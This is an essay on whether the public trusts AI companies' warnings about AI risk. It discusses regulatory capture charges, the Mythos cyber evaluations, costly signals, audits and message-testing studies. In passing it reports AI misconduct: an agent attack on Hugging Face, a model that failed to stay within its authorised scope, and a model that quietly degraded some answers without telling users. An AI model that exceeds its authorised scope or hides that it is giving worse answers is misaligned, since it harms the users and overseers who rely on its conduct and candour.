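Suspicion of secrecy is common among people who want AI models to be open to everyone. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that companies would not solve AI safety "behind the closed doors of a handful of frontier labs". The investor Gavin Baker claimed in August 2026 that Anthropic wanted only itself and the American government to decide who could use the most powerful systems. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker based this claim on a boast he had heard attributed to Amodei, which Anthropic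 called "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for models anyone can download.

The table lists evidence that would help to tell the readings apart.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Private messages match the public warnings, and the company gives up revenue it could have kept | Internal documents treat the danger as slight |
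| Advertisement | Outside testers find the model much weaker than the company claimed | The company publicises faults that put customers off |
| Bid for regulation | The rules it supports cost small rivals more than they cost the company | The rules exempt small rivals |
| Excuse for secrecy | The company refuses outside tests, or keeps a model closed after fixing the problem | It admits independent testers and lets them publish unwelcome results |

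An executive who warns about AI can be frightened of it, enjoy the publicity and prefer rules that suit his company, all at the same time, so evidence for one motive doesn't rule out the others. Motives can also change gradually. The essay *The Psychology of AI Doom* describes people who made mild statements about the dangers of AI, received attention and praise, and became more alarmist. Such people might have believed everything they said.

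### What the public thinks companies want

CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults conducted on 13–15 May 2026. The survey asked about possible reasons companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought that companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought that companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make people's tasks simpler. Some respondents must therefore have believed that companies wanted both more power and scientific and medical advances.

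The question was about why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. Someone who thinks a company wants power may dismiss its warning as a way to gain power, or may believe the warning because such a company seems likely to build something dangerous.

Two-thirds of respondents doubted that federal policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, including majorities at every age and level of education. Most Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were divided. Doubters were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs.

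Polls on trust in named executives are rare. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults in March and April 2026. One question quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether respondents trusted him to manage it. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about.

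Respondents' views of Grok, Musk's chatbot, mostly followed their views of Musk. He is an unusual case because so many people already have strong feelings about him. Most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, so a similar question about Amodei or Hassabis might measure little more than whether people had heard of him.

Respondents to the same survey were also told that an unnamed AI executive expected AI to eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Suspicion of the executive's motives was not among the main reactions. But the question asked how the forecast made people feel about AI, so they had little prompting to doubt the speaker.

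Distrust was more visible when YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 people what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Of these, 32% raised the companies' ethics and trustworthiness, mostly in negative terms, and a fifth raised existential risk. The respondents had chosen to chat with an AI, so the shares aren't nationally representative.

Executives disagree about what caused the distrust. Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He added that most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" will work (quoted in Willison, 2026). The CBS results fit either explanation. People may suspect AI companies of wanting power because they have long suspected big companies of it. But executives, including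 Amodei, keep predicting that AI will replace workers, which may be why people think the companies want it to.

### The charge of regulatory capture, October 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

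The reactions mostly followed political and financial ties. Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to make law for the whole country. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys"; his firm had invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks had interests as well, having made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

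According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* by citing Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He preferred a single federal standard but did not want to wait for Congress.

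The exemption is a good answer because regulation usually shuts out small firms through fixed costs. If complying with a law costs every company $5 million a year, that is 0.07% of revenue for a company that takes in $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate at the time, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. A law that exempts the start-up gives Anthropic no such advantage.

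Karpf makes a narrower accusation that this reply does not rebut. He argues that Anthropic wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such rules would cost its large rivals more than they cost Anthropic, regardless of their effect on start-ups. But a company that sincerely believed its practices prevented disasters would also want its rivals to adopt them.

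The dispute resumed in August 2026 over a more demanding proposal, that a regulator should test and approve the most powerful models before release. Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues, and predicted that it would hand the lead to China. Amodei said that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that competition can survive regulation, but food safety rules don't require restaurants to have each new dish approved before serving it.

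By December, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) was presenting Sacks as ahead of his time. The May 2025 remarks it quotes are milder than its headline. Sacks called loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but objected that Anthropic was exaggerating them without evidence. The text of SB 53 answers part of his charge about start-ups, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerates.

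### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

A claim about what a model can do is easier to test than a claim about motives. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. The company instead gave access to a small group of organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could first find and fix flaws in their own software.

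Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos found critical faults in every widely used operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check little of this, because 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of them. Publishing the rest would have helped attackers, which was a good reason to withhold them, but a company that was exaggerating could have given the same reason.

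Bankers and officials responded quickly to Anthropic's Mythos model. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said testing for AI risks had intensified. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, found that the model had frightened some business leaders outside the technology industry. According to Fortune, Yoshua Bengio said the model required urgent international cooperation.

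Security specialists were divided. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that many professors in his field saw "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. They explained the alarm by noting that security managers, and the firms that sell to them, have good reason to stress the worst case. Martin said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. The motive that Huang attributes to AI companies can therefore also affect the people who repeat their warnings.

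Within a week, the British government's AI Security Institute published an independent check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also gave Mythos a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which they thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

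However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. Martin compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

Willison wrote that the test backed up Anthropic's claims, while the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the question was still open. They were judging different claims. The test is good evidence that Mythos was better at hacking than earlier models, as Anthropic had said. Anthropic had also said that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe". That depends largely on how well real organisations defend themselves, which the test did not measure.

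In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). These rates are imprecise, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the institute's forecasts. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the capability as a marketing trick. But OpenAI had made similar progress within weeks, so Mythos was less exceptional than the announcement suggested. Withholding a model also protects the public only until another company releases a comparable one.

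Later events only partly supported the suspicion of secrecy. Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version of the model with safeguards, which it would have had little reason to do if the danger had only been an excuse to keep the model to itself. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that the public version did not tell users when it gave worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the policy so that the model would refuse openly or pass the request to a weaker model. The hidden restriction probably reduced developers' trust in Anthropic more than an open refusal would have.

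### From Hugging Face to the call for a slowdown

Three months later, the discussion turned to an actual event, the attack of July 2026, which OpenAI and Hugging Face both acknowledged. In August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI also announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks by the company's own standards.

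In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* days later.

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, found the timing suspicious and wrote that existential risk was Anthropic's marketing department. Alberto thought it did not matter whether someone had orchestrated Coxon's departure, because concern about AI safety had become mainstream either way. The timing is weak evidence of a planned campaign, because worried people who had all read about the same attack would also produce a cluster of warnings.

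Amodei acknowledges in the essay that people accuse his company of hype and regulatory capture. He also explains why he now wants a slowdown, although he thought the idea made little sense in 2023. He says the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means he came to favour a slowdown only when Anthropic was among the leaders.

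Other executives agreed with Amodei, but on different terms. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Musk, who had sided with Sacks a year earlier, now wrote "Dario is right". Delangue asked if Hugging Face could join Anthropic's programme of outside evaluators.

People who already suspected a cartel took agreement between competitors as confirmation. The American Conservative argues that AI companies lose money because each has to spend to keep up with the others, and that a joint slowdown would let them all cut back. Cutting losses is a plausible motive for OpenAI and Musk's company, which were both losing money. It fits Anthropic less well, since according to Karpf the company had just had two profitable quarters and was winning the race.

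Trump refused to slow down AI development. According to Alberto, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", which would be a reason to keep going even if he thought the warning was sincere.

At the end of September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

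The attack is well documented, but Amodei's forecast is still untested. He gave 6 to 12 months for a swarm that could take over the internet, a period that will end between March and September 2027. If nothing like that happens by then, his critics will say he was wrong, and he will be able to say the new safeguards worked. He could make the forecast easier to judge by naming a test in advance, such as a simulated network he expects models to be able to take over by a given date.

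### Costly signals

Talk is cheap, so distrustful listeners may learn more from what a company does. A costly signal is an act that people believe because it would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. She believes a company would halt a profitable project 40% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the company halts the project, her belief should rise to

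(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 67%.

Halting the project is persuasive because the company is eight times as likely to do it if the danger is real as if it isn't. This holds even if the company would probably carry on despite a real danger. If it does carry on, her belief in the danger should fall, but only to 14%, because she expected most companies to carry on in either case.

The result depends heavily on the 5% estimate. A pause also brings publicity and may placate regulators after an accident. If she thinks a company would pause 20% of the time for such reasons alone, the same pause raises her belief only to 33%, and at 40% it doesn't change her belief at all.

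By this standard, the decision to withhold Mythos was a fairly weak signal. Anthropic gave up some sales, but it gained worldwide attention and gave several very large companies access to the model. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, so the decision did no obvious financial damage.

OpenAI's two-week pause was also weak evidence of a wider danger. It followed an embarrassing attack by the company's own agents, and almost any company would stop to check its equipment after such an accident. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because it delayed a product in a competitive market. That decision is good evidence that the model really misbehaved in tests, but weaker evidence of extinction risk, since a company would also hold back a model that customers couldn't rely on.

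A joint slowdown would be an even weaker signal, though it might do more for safety. Amodei writes that coordination would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes his proposal more practical, but it also means a company could support it without being afraid of anything. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to admit outside evaluators.

The clearest sacrifices in these cases were a resignation and a loss of federal business, not pauses. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, according to NDTV, and few people would do that for publicity. Anthropic lost federal business by refusing certain military uses of its models. Slingshot Strategies found that this refusal won praise across party lines, and some respondents thought being blacklisted reflected well on the company. Coxon's resignation shows what one researcher believed, and the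 refusal shows that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, but neither is direct evidence of how dangerous AI is, because people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Promises are much easier to make than sacrifices. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that never meant to keep the pledge would have dropped it when it became inconvenient, but a sincere company might also have dropped it if it believed, as Amodei has long argued, that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals.

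Accepting his argument changes the calculation. If a frightened company would pause only 10% of the time, because it also fears its rivals, a pause raises the listener's belief that the company is frightened from 20% to 33%, rather than to 67%. If the company carries on, her belief falls only to 19%. Karpf's point that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the flotation is then much weaker, but Anthropic also loses its best way to prove that it is worried.

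### What outside audits can repair

An independent auditor could help where the company can't prove its own sincerity. Suppose a listener gives a 25% chance to a company's claim about what its new model can do, and an auditor then confirms the claim. If he thinks the auditor would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, his belief rises to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 75%.

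If a person thinks the company controls the auditor and that the auditor would approve 70% of false claims, an approval raises their belief in the company's claim only to 30%. An audit is therefore useful to a distrustful public only if people trust the auditor more than the company.

Karpf doubts that Amodei's embedded evaluators would deserve that trust. They would work inside Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs there, while the money to pay them equally would come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light. In his view, bank supervisors can do their work because the law requires banks to admit them and punishes banks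 that break the rules.

METR, which Amodei suggests as an evaluator, has ties to Anthropic. The American Conservative reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Karpf quotes a critic who objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. These ties give a distrustful listener a reason to expect approval whatever METR finds, but they don't show that its findings are wrong, and a reader can still check its evidence.

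A legal right of access would remove the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei wants that too. His essay calls on governments to require outside evaluators at other companies, so Karpf is unfair to say that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself. Another advantage of the AI Security Institute is that the British government pays for it, rather than the companies. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that the institute has run the same kinds of test since 2023 and could therefore compare Mythos with earlier models. But the institute depended on Anthropic for early access. An official auditor would also do little to convince the many Americans who doubt that their government can ensure appropriate use of AI.

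Some disagreements would remain even with a perfect auditor. The AI Security Institute tested what Mythos could do but did not examine why Anthropic had announced it so dramatically. No audit of today's models can settle what a much more capable one will do, or how much risk the public should accept in return for new medicines. People who object to a few companies deciding how much risk is acceptable would object just as strongly if every safety report were accurate.

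Audits would persuade more people if companies and auditors agreed beforehand which results would support the company's claim and which would contradict it. It would then have been hard for Willison and Quinn to read the Mythos results in opposite ways. Including evaluators who have reason to be critical would also help. Hugging Face is a good candidate because it was the victim of one AI company's agents and has argued publicly against leaving safety to a few closed laboratories. If it confirmed Anthropic's account of a dangerous model, suspicious readers would find that harder to dismiss than the same finding from METR.

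## Which messages and messengers change people's views

Distrust of the speaker is only one reason a warning about AI may change little. A person who hears that AI could escape human control may become more worried (concern) but still care more about paying the rent (ranking). The same person may want the government to test AI models (policy support) but never write to a representative about it (action). Campaigners and pollsters often mistake one of these outcomes for another. Most experiments measure concern or policy support a few minutes after people read a message.

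### What a short text can do

The 1,330 Americans whom Palm and colleagues surveyed in May 2024 appear to have been the control group of a larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Another 829 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, such as more accurate diagnoses and personalised teaching. An additional 877 read an article of similar length on its risks in the same areas, such as surveillance and harm by unfeeling robots. All three groups then rated AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points compared with the control group, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40.

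The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it kept more of its hasty respondents. If careful readers are warier of AI than hasty ones, this would exaggerate the effect of the article about risks and understate the effect of the other article. The 1.2-point difference between the two groups of readers doesn't have this problem, because the same rule applied to both.

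A single sentence changes people's views much less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) found that 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI. Support was 59% among those who read a sentence about AI's benefits and 55% among those who read a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity".

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing, a paragraph saying that AI could cut energy use in buildings, or a paragraph saying that it could consume as much electricity as a whole country. The table compares this experiment with the one in *Science Communication*. The two experiments used different scales, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the scale's length.

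| Text | Belief that AI's effects will be good | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's risks | −13% | +3.5% |
| Article on AI's benefits | +7% | No change detected |
| Paragraph on AI's energy use | −15% | +2.7% |
| Paragraph on AI saving energy | +10% | −2.1% (may be chance) |

The two warnings changed beliefs about AI roughly four or five times as much as they changed support for regulation, partly because the questions about beliefs were close to what people had just read. Someone who has read that AI uses a lot of electricity only has to remember this to rate its effect on the environment as worse. Deciding whether the government should regulate AI takes a further step.

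Policy support changed much more when the policy followed directly from the text. After people read that AI could save energy in buildings, their support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15 points on a 200-point scale, three-quarters as much as their beliefs about AI and the environment changed. Campaigners for safety tests may therefore do better to explain what a test would catch than to describe a catastrophe and hope readers think of testing.

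Neither experiment shows how long the effects last. The *Science Communication* study reports only immediate results, and Brodeur and colleagues leave the question to future research. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, is a rare attempt to measure how long such effects last for AI risk. About 3,000 people read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth, and the author asked them to answer further questions some weeks later. This method could show whether readers stayed convinced, but people who read such a blog and return for a second survey are probably more interested in arguments about AI than most people.

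### Does it matter who is speaking?

Nobody appears to have published a good experiment in which a scientist, an AI executive, a politician from each party and a cleric give the same warning about AI risk. Brodeur and colleagues come closest, having randomly attributed their paragraphs either to scientists or to the news. The attribution affected only one of many outcomes, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

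Messengers may still matter. The two versions differed by only a few words, and the news version reported what scientists had found. Neither speaker had an obvious reason to deceive, whereas distrust of AI companies is mostly about their motives.

Evidence from other subjects is mixed on whether the messenger matters. Brodeur and colleagues cite an experiment on home heating in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness were about equally persuasive. During the pandemic, unvaccinated Republicans were more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine after seeing Republican leaders endorse it than after seeing Democrats do so. The messenger's party may matter for AI risk too if the parties' leaders continue to take opposing sides.

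Climate campaigners often cite how many scientists agree rather than rely on one speaker. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for beneficial uses of AI. They would be harder to use for AI risk because researchers disagree widely about the danger. Campaigners could honestly say that most AI researchers want safety research to have higher priority, but not that most expect a catastrophe.

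The best hint about executives as messengers comes from focus groups, not an experiment. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants used a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The late July 2026 script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. We can't tell whether conservatives distrusted these executives or would have rejected the same warnings from anyone.

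Researchers could separate these explanations without inventing any quotations, because Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore all signed the same statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. An experiment could show everyone the statement, name one randomly chosen signatory to some participants and none to the others, and compare the two groups' answers.

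Campaigners are choosing messengers without this evidence. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that had 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Viewers may well trust a familiar presenter more than a campaign group, but the view count doesn't show whether any of them changed their minds.

### Extinction or jobs

Campaigners also disagree about whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised people and that warnings about jobs and children would work better. They think that reminders of death make people defensive, that forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI feel unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth, and that people pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have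 borrowed these ideas from other subjects and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

Their main evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of 18 messages at random. Respondents chose the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. A simple way to score a message in such a test is

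(times chosen as "most" − times chosen as "least") / times shown.

Each of the six themes had three messages. Those about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about extinction scored lowest.

This test can rank messages, but it can't show that any of them would mobilise anyone. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average about zero whatever people think. One of the 18 messages would come first even if none would make anyone sign a petition. Even the winning theme might mobilise few people, because in focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues also describe, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

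The paper's abstract also exaggerates slightly when it says that extinction was the weakest theme "across all demographics", a claim repeated in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*. In the detailed results, extinction was the worst or second worst theme for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Staff at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote the paper. They are campaigners with a stake in the kind of public campaign they recommend. But they also fear extinction and say that early warnings of it moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also argues that protests against future superintelligence "can only rally so many people".

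Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about job losses and harmful chatbots will lead to independent audits, testing before release and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. There is some evidence that concern can spread from one harm to another. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the paragraph about electricity also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points on a 200-point scale. Still, someone who becomes gloomier about AI in general won't necessarily support rules to prevent humans from losing control of it.

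### The case for saying what one fears

The main objection to this strategy is that it is dishonest. A campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone, but talks about jobs because that message tests better, misleads voters about what she believes. Anyone who finds out has reason to discount her next warning, because she would choose whichever warning worked. Her opponents could find out easily, since Trippenbach and colleagues published the strategy.

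An advocate who mainly fears extinction but talks about jobs first could say that she sincerely worries about both, and that choosing which to mention first isn't dishonest. That is a good defence if she would support protecting workers even if doing so did nothing to prevent extinction. Nobody appears to have tested how much trust advocates would lose by softening their message in this way. To measure it, an experimenter could show everyone the same appeal about jobs, then tell half of them that its author's main fear is extinction.

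Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that warning people about extinction from AI distracts them from its present harms, so those who give such warnings need not worry much about that effect.

A long and blunt argument for the danger can also raise people's estimates of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before the event. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

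This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and about half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys. Soares and Kestin also ran the study themselves. But the event shows that some people will listen to an hour-long discussion of extinction without becoming defensive and rejecting it.

The events of 2026 may also have made loss of control seem less abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. For its August focus groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack, and reports that many participants were horrified and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction, so this wasn't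 a controlled comparison.

Most participants had not heard of the attack before they came. So in mid-August, mentioning it could make a warning more persuasive, but the attack had probably done little by itself to make the public think about loss of control. This may have changed, because the attack got much more coverage in the following weeks. Repeatedly asking people which problems matter most to them, without mentioning AI, would show whether it has.

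### Why concern seldom becomes action

People can be concerned about a risk and still rank it low. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% of people in their own five-country survey were concerned about its effect on jobs. These shares are similar, but when people had to choose, jobs came first and extinction last. AI as a whole ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

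People may also reject a warning because they care more about something else, rather than because they think AI is safe. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of respondents agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other priorities were more important (36%).

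Support for AI policies doesn't depend on fear of catastrophe. In July, participants in the Engagious groups supported all six proposals they heard, including government safety tests and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future disasters. A campaign for safety tests could therefore succeed without convincing anyone that extinction is likely.

Making a danger feel personal, as Trippenbach and colleagues advise, may increase concern without changing what people want the government to do. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine*, using dangers unrelated to AI. An AI system helped people write a story about how cuts to science funding, or a cyberattack on satellites, would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one with the AI made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard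 deviations). But support for protective policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Opinions on science funding may be more settled, though the two experiments also asked different questions about policy.

People can easily tell a researcher that AI worries them, but ranking AI higher means ranking another issue lower. They may like a policy in principle and still expect the government to carry it out badly. They may also think that signing a petition or phoning an official is a waste of time unless many others do the same. One short article is unlikely to overcome all of these obstacles.

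Action is also expensive to study. Suppose that 5% of people would sign a petition anyway, and a message raises this to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² = 2,200

people in each group, more than in any group in the experiments above. Asking people whether a message affected them is much cheaper but less reliable, because some may say yes only to please the researchers.

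### Who is easiest to persuade

People new to a subject seem to change their minds most. This was true at Harvard and in the science funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, where policy support rose by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. Since most people know little about AI risk, a good explanation could have a large effect, but a good rebuttal might undo it just as easily. The articles in the *Science Communication* experiment gave only one side, so the results don't show whether the explanation or the rebuttal would have more effect on people who heard both.

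There is less evidence on party differences. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Conservatives in the Engagious groups accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would flout the rules or that officials would enforce them incompetently. Conservatives and liberals might therefore both respond better to a proposal that explains who would enforce it and how.

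Nobody seems to have tested convincingly whether education or prior trust changes the effect of a warning about AI. Prior trust ought to matter if people reason about a speaker's motives, but showing this would take a large sample. If researchers split a sample into equal halves, such as people who trust scientists and people who don't, the margin of error on the difference between the effects in the two halves is twice the margin on the overall effect. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the article on risks raised support for regulation by 0.21 points. The margin on the difference between two halves of that sample would be about 0.3 points, which is larger than the overall effect.
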